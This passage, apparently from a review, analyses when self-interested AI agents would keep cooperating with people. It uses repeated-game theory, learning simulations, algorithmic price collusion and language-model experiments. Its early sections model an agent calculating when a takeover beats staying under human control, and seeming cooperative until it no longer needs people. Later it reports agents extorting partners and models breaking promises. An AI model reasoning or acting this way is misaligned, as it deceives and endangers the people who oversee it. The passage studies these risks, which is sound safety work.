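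Even if an agent depends on people now, both sides may expect that dependence to end. If the shop and the artist know the week in which a machine will replace the artist, they have a known last round, which removes the reason to cooperate from the start. After that week, the artist can't punish the shop by bringing leftovers instead of good pieces, because the shop won't care which it gets.

An uncertain end does less damage. Like the risk that the artist leaves town, a chance $h$ that dependence ends after each round only lowers the shop's discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-h)$. What the shop earns after the end makes no difference, provided that this is the same however it has treated the artist. Cooperation pays as long as

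$$\gamma(1-h) \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, this holds for any weekly chance of ending up to 66%. If the good shelf costs the shop 2.7 instead, the limit is about 9%, at which the relationship is expected to last eleven more weeks. In theory, then, a relationship that will probably end within three months can support cooperation. One that will certainly end in ten years can't, but only if both sides are sure of the date and of each other's reasoning.

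As AI improves, the chance of a replacement will probably rise. If both sides know the week when it will pass 9% for good, the shop will defect from that week on, and that week becomes a known last round. Cooperation can survive only if the two sides are unsure when, or whether, the chance will get that high.

The same thing can happen in the takeover model. Take an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown per step that would keep 30% of its reward without people. If that never changes, staying is worth about 50 steps of reward and a takeover about 30, so it stays. But if robots that can do all human work will arrive in 50 steps whoever is in charge, its options are worth:

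| Plan | Value in steps of reward |
|---|---|
| Never take over | 50 |
| Wait for the robots, then take over | 68 |
| Take over now and live on 30% until the robots arrive | 72 |

The agent now does best by taking over at once, even though it will depend on people for another 50 steps, because waiting exposes it to 50 more chances of shutdown. If it needs people to build the robots, it does better by waiting, and it will seem cooperative until the robots are finished.

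A patient agent would also accept a long period without reward if it could then earn its full reward forever in safety. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would accept up to 68 steps without reward. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it would accept up to 2,395, which is about six and a half years if each step is a day. Humans therefore have much weaker protection if replacing them is slow than if it is impossible.

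### Promises that stop paying

People could try to make a deal with an AI while it still needs them. They might let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to use a large share of the universe's resources for a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that the AI would break this promise.

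Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have a human sense of honour. People sometimes keep promises after they have stopped benefiting from them, probably because a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than one that applied only when a person's reputation was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training is unlikely to produce the same general distaste. They also think a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a bargain, since nobody could punish it. They compare it to the European powers that drove Native Americans off land promised by treaty once the tribes could no longer resist and the Europeans had no future cooperation to protect. They acknowledge that other Europeans mostly kept their treaties, but attribute this to human honour, which varies a great deal.

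Their argument applies even if the AI doesn't want to cheat. If a laboratory and its AI both know that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that will destroy them both, the AI has every reason to make a binding promise, and perhaps it can. But the laboratory can't distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake, much as someone buying a used car can't tell whether it works. A car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't is worth buying for $8,000 only if the chance that it works is at least 80%. A dishonest dealer who sees that the buyer can't tell which cars work will offer the broken ones. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its own mind, but the laboratory couldn't check the tools.

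Agents that can read each other's minds can cooperate without playing repeatedly. Researchers at MIRI studied programs that could examine each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might trust each other this way. Humans can't trust a young AI this way, because they would have to predict what it will decide after it has become far more intelligent.

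Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They expect this training to fail in a superintelligence, and they compare the weaker AI's promise to one an adult made at age four. The difficulty of verifying an AI's promise is a serious problem whatever the AI values. The prediction that trained honesty won't last is less secure, because it is based on analogies to evolution and childhood rather than experiments.

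### Reputation, rivals and law

Reputation might give an AI a reason to keep its word after it stops needing people. Assadi makes this kind of argument for AI property rights, saying that AIs that rob humans undermine a system they all rely on. But if AIs can inspect one another, they may see that one of them cheats only those who can't inspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a dealer who is honest with car mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else. Its betrayal of people would then be weak evidence of how it would treat other AIs.

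In one of Thompson's cases, the threat of moving production to a rival restrains the AI, but this works only while the AIs still want what people produce. Rival AIs might protect people more directly by making a takeover dangerous for the AI that attempts it. Suppose that humans would shut an agent down with a 1% chance per step, and that after a takeover rivals would destroy it with a 0.5% chance per step. Even an extremely patient agent can then expect only about 200 steps at a fraction $k$ of full reward after a takeover, compared with about 100 steps of full reward under human control. It loses by taking over if $k$ is below about a half, and more patience doesn't lower that limit.

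Competition between AIs could also start a conflict with humans sooner. Saklakov suggests that one AI might confront humans early to get ahead of another, and conjectures, without proof, that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise all the rest. Nobody knows which effect of rivalry would be stronger.

The law can restrain even an agent that doesn't need people, as long as people can enforce it. Grace notes that incentives keep most ill-intentioned people from doing anything too harmful, and that an AI's power may depend on the jobs, rights and positions that humans give it. An AI whose earnings go to its owners may never build up much power of its own. Grace expects incentives to work on a narrower range of goals as AIs become more capable, and they stop working altogether on an AI that no government can punish.

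Thompson suggests that people could still pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does, as they might pay a factory to pollute less. But they would need to have something it wanted, and a self-sufficient AI doesn't rely on anything people produce. A more promising approach is to have the AI go first. Thompson's model includes zinc sales in which the AI pays before people deliver, so they don't have to trust its promise. People could likewise insist that an AI fulfill its side of a larger bargain while it still needs them. But the AI might later be strong enough to take back what it had given them.

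## Whether patient reinforcement learning agents learn to cooperate

An agent can fail to learn to treat people well even if it depends on them and is patient enough to benefit from doing so. The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation once each expects it of the other. A reinforcement learning agent starts without that expectation and has to learn from its own rewards that cooperating benefits it, usually while its partner is still learning too.

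### How learners miss a good equilibrium

Suppose the shop and the artist are two learning programs that both start out defecting every week. If the shop tries cooperating once, it loses 1 and gains nothing, because the artist still brings leftovers. It would discover the benefit only if both started cooperating in the same week and kept doing so. If each chooses at random in 10% of weeks (an exploration rate of 10%) and otherwise defects, each cooperates in 5% of weeks, and both cooperate in the same week about once in 400 weeks.

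More exploration makes these coincidences more common, but an artist who acts at random doesn't react to what the shop did last week, so the shop's best reply is to defect. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes the same point about pricing programs, which can't learn to collude while a rival sets prices at random. And because the artist is learning too, the artist's responses may have changed by the time the shop has worked them out.

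Whether learning agents cooperate depends heavily on the settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two learners in the prisoner's dilemma may reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on how fast they learn and how much they discount the future. Garrido-Merchán warns against crediting such results to the learning algorithm. If the patience threshold for cooperation is a discount factor of 1/2, an experiment that finds defection at $\gamma = 0.4$ and cooperation at $\gamma = 0.6$ has only measured that threshold.

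### Strategies that learners can settle on

Geng and colleagues, whose learners can cooperate in a one-shot donation game only by exploring too little, also worked out when cooperation lasts in repeated games. Their learners use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimated returns, $Q(o,a)$, for taking action $a$ in situation $o$. In the repeated donation game, the situation is what both players did in the previous round, so there are four situations and eight estimates. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate and sometimes explores. It then corrects the estimate for the action it took:

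$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $o'$ is the next situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the correction. (Geng and colleagues average the corrections over a batch of rounds.) Suppose a shop with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ expects a return of 21 from defecting after mutual cooperation. It defects, earns 3 and reaches a situation where its highest estimated return is 18. The new estimate of the return from defecting is $3 + 0.9 \times 18 = 19.2$, so the shop moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards it, from 21 to 20.82.

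To test whether learners can settle on a strategy, Geng and colleagues assume that both players already follow it and calculate the return from each action in each of the four situations. If the action the strategy prescribes is strictly better in every situation, small errors in the estimates disappear and the strategy is stable.

One example is win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. If one player defects after mutual cooperation, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains $c$ at once and loses $b-c$ one round later, so cooperating is better if $\gamma(b-c) > c$. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the discounted return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 20 for cooperating and 19.2 for defecting once. At $\gamma = 0.4$, it is 3.33 for cooperating and 3.53 for defecting once.

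These are the conditions when exploration is rare:

| Strategy | Stable when | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgiving (the grim trigger) | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b−c) | γ > 1/2 |
| Cooperate with partners of good reputation, seen with probability q | γq > c/b | γ > 2/3 if q = 0.5 |
| Always defect | always | always |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never |
| Always cooperate | never | never |

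Win-stay lose-shift requires more patience than the unforgiving strategy because its punishment lasts only one round. It also requires more patience when players explore more, because accidents interrupt the cooperation that rewards players for not defecting. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the threshold discount factor is 0.51 at an exploration rate of 1%, 0.65 at 10% and 0.89 at 20%. At 25%, no discount factor is high enough.

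Tit-for-tat fails because it gives a learner no reason to retaliate. Against a partner who copies the learner's last move, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 this round and raises it by 3 in the next, whatever happened before. A learner with $\gamma$ above 1/3 therefore does best by always cooperating, even right after its partner defects, when a tit-for-tat player would defect. Once the learner stops retaliating, its partner can defect without losing anything.

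The unforgiving strategy has the opposite fault, because very patient players won't carry out its punishment. Suppose $b = 3$, $c = 1$, and both players are stuck in permanent defection with an exploration rate of 1%. Each still cooperates by accident in one round out of 200. A player who cooperates on purpose gives up 1 for a one-in-200 chance that the other cooperates by accident in the same round. That would restart cooperation, and the player would then gain 2 a round for about 200 rounds. A player patient enough to give those rounds nearly full weight expects to gain almost 2 from this chance, more than the 1 it gives up, so it stops punishing. This happens above a discount factor of about 0.995.

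### Reaching cooperation and staying there

Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, so patience doesn't guarantee that learners will stop defecting. But Geng and colleagues found in simulations that learners whose initial estimates favoured defection ended up playing win-stay lose-shift. This was possible because a learner that updates from a small batch of rounds gets noisy estimates, and the noise can push it out of mutual defection. The conditions were also favourable, with a benefit five times the cost, a discount factor of 0.999 and an exploration rate that started at 100% and fell to 1%.

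Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept exploration constant, as a business might if its market kept changing. Their learners never settle for good, so what matters is the share of time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will dominate if win-stay lose-shift beats its alternative by a wider margin than always-defect does. In the donation game these margins are $\gamma(b-c) - c$ and $c$ when exploration is rare, so the prediction is

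$$\gamma > \frac{2c}{b-c}.$$

This threshold is exactly double the one for stability. With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$ it is 1/2. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ it is 1, which no discount factor exceeds, so even extremely patient learners should defect most of the time, although a cooperative strategy is stable at discount factors of 1/2 and above.

The prediction is a rule of thumb, but it did well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of settings, each run ten times for 200 million rounds. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome gets at most 0.5. The unforgiving strategy that the simplest argument for patience relies on almost never appeared. Meylahn and Schäfer tested discount factors only up to 0.85, because above that the learners often hadn't settled after 200 million rounds. The simulations therefore don't show whether the prediction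 holds for more patient learners.

### Reputation and group size

Many customers never visit the same shop twice, so they can't retaliate, but they can warn others. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, a player who defects gets a bad reputation, and with probability $q$ the next partner notices it and withholds $b$. Defecting saves $c$ and loses $\gamma q b$ on average, which gives the condition in the table. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation if partners see reputations less than a third of the time. The model assumes that everyone already refuses to help a player with a visibly bad reputation, so the learners only have to learn how to treat players with good reputations.

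In most simulations, patience and reputation reinforce each other. Cooperation rose with the discount factor in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), and fell when agents learned so fast that new experience overwrote the old. However, *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) found that a very large discount factor cancelled the benefit of reputation. Its agents played their neighbours, and groups of cooperators benefited from their good reputations where they bordered on defectors. This local advantage had little effect once agents weighted distant returns almost as heavily as immediate ones.

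Patience also does less in large groups. Geng and colleagues model $k$ players who can each pay into a common pool, which grows by a factor $r$ before everyone gets an equal share. The factor is $r_A$ in good times and $r_B$ in bad times. Each defector makes bad times more likely, and good times return only if everybody cooperates. When the future matters enough for players to restore good times, cooperating throughout is stable if

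$$k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B).$$

With values of 2.8 and 1.2, a group of four can sustain this kind of cooperation only if the discount factor is above 0.75, and a group of five can't sustain it at all. A player in a larger group has less effect on what happens next, so it gains less by holding back.

Under a harsher strategy, players abandon the pool for good after one bad spell. This can sustain cooperation in groups of any size if the players are patient enough. Ten players would need a discount factor above 0.8. But a single accident ends cooperation permanently, as under the grim trigger.

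### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Researchers were looking for ways to avoid mutual defection long before these conditions were known. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating requires a series of actions rather than a single choice. A common example is the Coin Game, in which each of two players gains from collecting any coin but hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour.

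One approach is to change the rewards from outside. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) added a planning agent that gave extra rewards and penalties to learners that would otherwise mostly have defected. They learned to cooperate, and in some games they continued to do so after Baumann switched the planner off. In other games, cooperation depended on continued incentives.

Another approach is to let each agent take its partner's learning into account. In a 2018 method called LOLA, an agent predicts how its behaviour will change its partner's next update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that independent learners kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA agents surprised their designers by rediscovering tit-for-tat. M-FOS, a 2022 successor, learns to influence a partner over many updates without a model of how the partner learns.

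In effect, such an agent has a longer horizon, since it plans for how its partner's behaviour will change as well as for the next few rounds. Whether the partner benefits depends on whether it can do the same. Against a naive learner, which treats the other player's behaviour as fixed, the plan that earns the most reward is extortion, which means cooperating just enough to teach the partner to cooperate and defecting the rest of the time.

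*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how extortion can turn into cooperation. The researchers trained agents that could remember the whole game. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against simple programs with random strategies. Because their partners varied, they learned to work out whom they were playing and adapt within a game. Their adaptability let a new agent, trained against one of them, learn to extort it. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both did. Agents ended up defecting against each other if they trained only against other learners or were told in advance whom they were playing.

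The contrast between equal and unequal partners is starkest in Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They used machine learning to find a new learning rule, called DUOS, by searching for one that maximised an agent's return over its whole lifetime of up to 100 matches. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects, it did the following by the end of a 50-match test:

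| Partner | DUOS cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 16.4% | 92.9% |
| Copy of itself | almost always | almost always |

At these rates, DUOS earns about 4.4 a round against the naive learner, which earns about 0.6, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed on its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore drew out the cooperation in the original games by changing its own behaviour over time.

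Two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, whenever DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two rewards. The result is less impressive because they had built concern for copies of DUOS, but not for the naive learner, into the objective.

Language models can also learn to exploit a partner's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairs of small models to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both models were naive, both ended up defecting. When one model trained on a history that spanned several of its partner's updates, it learned to steer the naive partner into cooperating while it defected.

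### Programs that learn to keep prices high

When two shops keep their prices high together, each does better than if it undercut the other. They are cooperating in the sense of the donation game, but their customers pay more. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learning programs, set to maximise their own profits, learned to keep prices high together without communicating.

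*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Each program had a discount factor of 0.95 and chose among 15 prices after seeing both firms' last prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs' final prices averaged 0.67.

Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to punishment. When they forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The discount factor matters because the gain from undercutting is immediate and the losses come later, so a program that placed no weight on future profits would do better by undercutting. In the replication, undercutting gained 0.035 in the first period and lost a discounted 0.208 afterwards. It was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

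But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found little sign that the programs had learned to punish. The programs responded with the same price drop whether a rival raised or cut its price. When matched against a strict punisher that began by cooperating, 77% of them undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable, but the best possible plan for deviating raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs had stopped exploring before they found this plan, which suggests that prices stayed high because of insufficient exploration, similar to what Geng and colleagues found in the one-shot donation game.

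Patience may not be necessary for high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite earlier studies in which high prices came from programs that couldn't punish, or from short-sighted ones that never evaluated the prices they hadn't charged. But Calvano and colleagues argued in a later paper that the collusion is genuine partly because it depends on the discount factor. The replication used only one discount factor, so it can't show whether collusion depends on it.

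High prices also depended on which programs played each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had let rematched programs keep learning, and those programs partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands of periods. That is more than two years if a shop changes its prices every hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, so a firm would probably train its program beforehand. If two firms did this separately, their programs would start out competing.

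These criticisms apply to simple programs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested more advanced ones that maximise average profit without discounting future profits. In some runs, they learned to collude much faster than the Q-learners and, unlike the Q-learners, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's. The paper also cites research on German petrol stations, where collusion took a couple of years to develop after pricing algorithms spread, about as long as it takes people.

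### What carries over to people

None of these simulations includes a human participant. The pricing simulations represent customers with a formula in which purchases fall as prices rise, and DUOS's victim is a program. The conditions on $\gamma$ apply to an agent that deals with a person if the person responds as the model's partner would, but a person might not, for several reasons.

The most serious is that people may be unable to withhold much. Suppose that a customer who has been cheated can take away only a fraction $f$ of the benefit $b$, because the shop is the only one in town and the customer still has to eat. If the customer does this forever, honest trade is better for the shop when

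$$\gamma f > \frac{c}{b}.$$

This condition has the same form as the one for reputation. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a customer who can withhold half is protected only if the shop's discount factor is above 2/3, and no amount of patience protects a customer who can withhold only a quarter. A competing shop nearby raises $f$, and honest public reviews raise $q$.

Being outnumbered by copies of an agent matters less in one-to-one trade than when people have to act together, for example to bring down prices across a whole market. In one-to-one trade, a shop that loses a customer loses everything that customer was worth to it, and $c/b$ is the same whether the shop has one customer or a million. When people have to act together, each person has little influence on the outcome, as in the large groups studied by Geng and colleagues, while copies of one agent may act as a single player.

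Learning slowly puts people at a disadvantage mainly because copies of an agent can pool what they learn. An agent that deals with thousands of customers could find out which treatment keeps them paying long before any one customer had enough experience to notice. But learning faster isn't enough to prevent exploitation. In tests, DUOS exploited a naive learner that adapted after every match, and faster than any learner DUOS had met in training. The learner lost because it assumed that DUOS's current behaviour would not change. A person who suspects that a run of good service is meant to set up a bad deal can refuse that deal, even when accepting it would be better in the short term, and this can make extortion unprofitable. We don't know whether people would do this against an agent trained to prevent it.

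## How language models play repeated games with programs and with people

The learning programs in those simulations learned from scratch and could need thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. A language model's training text already includes descriptions of games like these, and a researcher can tell the model in one sentence how much future payoffs count. The researcher can therefore test foresight by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing only the stated discount factor, the wording of the instructions or the partner. A player with foresight should change its behaviour when the best choice changes and not otherwise.

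Such tests reveal little about how patient a model is by default. A model that plays as if $\gamma$ were 0.99 because its instructions gave that number might weigh the future quite differently when the instructions don't specify $\gamma$.

### One game, three discount factors

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had nine copies of a model play a version of the donation game with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$. In each round, one agent decides whether to give up 1 so that another receives 5. Agents alternate between the two roles, and no two meet twice, so they can't repay a favour or a slight directly. But the recipient posts a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism, that later partners can read.

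If those messages work, a donor who gives up 1 now can expect 5 at its next turn to receive, so the patience threshold is the familiar $c/b$, here 0.2. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own discounted total and tried one discount factor below the threshold and two above it. The agents cooperated at these rates, averaged over five runs:

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
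| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Seven of the eight models cooperated more at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.1. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini came closest to the theory. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost every time, whatever the discount factor. Llama 4 Maverick almost never cooperated at 0.5, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since universal defection is still an equilibrium there. Some of the averages have standard errors of over 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

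DeepSeek's written reasoning shows that it could calculate the returns from cooperating and defecting. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it put the return from cooperating at about 2, which is correct for a donor who alternates between giving 1 and getting 5, because $(-1 + 5 \times 0.5)/(1 - 0.5^2) = 2$. It put the return from defecting at about −0.33, which is what an agent gets if it defects once and then keeps giving while nobody gives to it. Defecting permanently would return 0, which is better than −0.33 but still less than 2.

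Zhu and colleagues also varied what they told the agents about the game's length, which was always 36 rounds. When the instructions described the game as endless, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, DeepSeek with thinking on cooperated every time and o4-mini 98% of the time. When the instructions announced the 36 rounds, the rates were 0% and 2%. Both models reasoned backward from the known last round to the first. GPT-4o Mini still cooperated 96% of the time when told the length.

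The instructions included a short lesson on how to find an equilibrium, which might have revealed the answer. But DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini still cooperated every time in the endless game without the lesson. For o4-mini, it mattered more that the agents agreed on what recipients' messages meant. Its cooperation fell to 20% when recipients could post only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had said which was good, but rose to 99% once the agents knew that 1 meant approval.

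In another test, six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers chose what to order. Low-quality goods cost the sellers less. Sellers run by DeepSeek with thinking on supplied high quality 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% of the time with them. Both buyers and sellers earned more when there were reviews. The agents' instructions made them selfish and far-sighted, and the self-interest argument predicts this kind of honesty from such agents.

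### A reminder about the long run

A model can have a long-term goal and still fail to think ahead. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Each model played 50 games against each of four programs, two generous and two extortionate.

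The more generous program starts by cooperating and keeps doing so as long as the model does. If the model defects, the program still cooperates some of the time. The harsher extortionist starts by defecting. It never cooperates right after the model defects, and it cooperates only 54% to 69% of the time after the model cooperates.

Three of the five were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. One of them, Qwen3-8B, often reasoned as follows. Let $p$ be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average, while defecting earns

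$$5p + 1(1-p) = 4p + 1.$$

The second number is larger for any $p$, so the model defected. That would be right in a single round, but it is wrong over 30 rounds because $p$ depends on what the model does. Against the more generous program, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one who always defects earns about 2.2. Qwen treated its partner's behaviour as fixed, which is the same mistake the naive learners exploited by DUOS made.

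Jung and colleagues compared how often each model cooperated with the generous programs and with the extortionate ones. Qwen cooperated with the generous programs 53 percentage points more often and a small DeepSeek model 33 points more often, but the difference was only 7 points for Gemma and 2 for Olmo. Llama cooperated with the extortionate ones 12 points more often.

They then added a sentence reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen's gap grew from 53 points to 80. It now kept cooperating with generous partners throughout the game, while its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed as quickly as before. Llama, the only other model that got the reminder, barely changed. The original instructions had already stated the number of rounds and told the models to maximise their total score, so the reminder prompted Qwen to work out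 what its existing goal required rather than giving it a longer-term one.

Jung and colleagues treat the wider gap as an improvement, but a player who wanted only the highest total would have given in to the extortionists. Against the harsher one, constant cooperation earns about 1.9 a round and mutual defection earns 1. So the reminder didn't make Qwen perfectly maximise its long-run total. But refusing to give in also cuts the extortionist's own payoff from about 3.7 a round to 1. A partner able to learn would then have a reason to stop extorting, a benefit the score doesn't count.

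### A tournament against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested whether language models adapt to their partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models played in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, including tit-for-tat. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The models generally cooperated with cooperative strategies and defected against hostile ones.

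The best model then played opponents that kept one strategy and opponents that switched partway through, and ten people did the same:

| Player and opponent | Cooperation rate | Rounds needed to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Model, fixed strategy | 81.4% | 2.1 |
| Person, fixed strategy | 78.5% | 3.2 |
| Model, strategy switch | 66.8% | 3.7 |
| Person, strategy switch | 62.3% | 5.4 |
| Person, AI opponent | 69.1% | 4.9 |

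Singh and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more than models in the long run after a switch, but their own figures show the opposite. Their reported payoff of 4.25 for the model against fixed strategies is also puzzling, because a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 a round, even if the opponent always cooperates. Given these problems and the sample of only ten human players, the comparison with people deserves little weight. The figures also don't separate games with a known end from games without one, and comparing the two would have tested foresight.

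### Promises with and without a future

In a one-shot game, nobody can punish a player later for breaking a promise, so only the player's own reluctance to break it can stop them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six such games in groups of three to five players. In the instructions, they told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would really do.

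On average the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%. The models took 73% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise when doing so didn't harm the group, but only 38% when it did. In most cases they didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

However, the experimenters assigned these promises to the models, so that every model would face the same choices, and told the models to maximise their own outcome. The result is therefore better evidence of how models play one-shot games than of whether they keep their word.

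A sequel, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment but adds only 1.2 to that diner's share of the bill, so each is tempted to order it. If everyone does, each gets a payoff of 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

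Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its promises in the first round of this game, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Repetition made both models more honest in a game about contributing to a common pool, where they went from breaking nearly every promise to breaking few. But it made GPT-5.2 less honest in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss that spares everyone else. There, the share of promises it broke rose from 10% to over a third.

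Honesty also differs from cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its promises by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and its groups averaged a payoff of 2.99 per player. The GPT-5.2 groups broke almost as many promises but ordered the expensive dish, and each player got 2. An agent can also be honest without cooperating, for example by announcing that it will contribute nothing and then contributing nothing.

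Groups that mixed different models had a further problem because some models treated an announcement as a commitment and others ignored it. This produced winners and losers in the first round, and the gap between them lasted through all ten rounds.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Qwen's single-round sums suggest that reasoning undermines cooperation. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Piedrahita and others that came to a similar conclusion about public goods games, where players pay into a common pool. But their own results are more mixed. The cleanest comparison uses DeepSeek-V3.1, because the same model can run with its thinking mode on or off. All the settings below include public messages:

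| Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, γ = 0.1 | 27% | 0% |
| Donation game, γ = 0.5 | 90% | 80% |
| Donation game, γ = 0.99 | 94% | 100% |
| Both players donate at once, γ = 0.99 | 68% | 100% |
| Sellers who supply high quality, γ = 0.99 | 71% | 99% |

Thinking removed cooperation where cooperating didn't earn more, and usually increased it where it did. The exception is the donation game at 0.5, where the difference is within the margin of error. Reasoning seems to bring a model's behaviour closer to its incentives, whether those favour cooperation or defection. If the reasoning considers only one round, as Qwen's did, it leads to defection even where cooperation would earn more.

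This is good news for people only while the incentives favour cooperation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at $\gamma = 0.1$, when it gained nothing by doing so. A partner could easily exploit that habit, but it would also protect people who had nothing left to offer. A model that reasons well and cares only about its own return will notice when people have nothing left to offer and stop cooperating with them. These models were following instructions to be selfish, though, and a model that gave weight to its partner's payoff could reason just as carefully and still cooperate.

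### The machine penalty

All the partners described so far were programs, apart from ten people in the tournament. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that people often cooperate less with a partner when they know it is artificial, a recurrent finding called the machine penalty. They are also more willing to exploit a machine and feel less guilty about it. The penalty appears outside the laboratory too, where drivers are more likely to refuse right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver.

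*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents built on GPT-4 could close the gap. In the experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each choice, the two players exchanged four messages. The partner was either another student or an agent with one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help the student, the selfish one aimed only to raise its own score, and the fair one balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

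Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated much less with the selfish agents, but also about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents kept all their promises, but students broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents. When students guessed how other participants would treat a cooperative agent, some expected them to cooperate in return and others expected them to exploit it.

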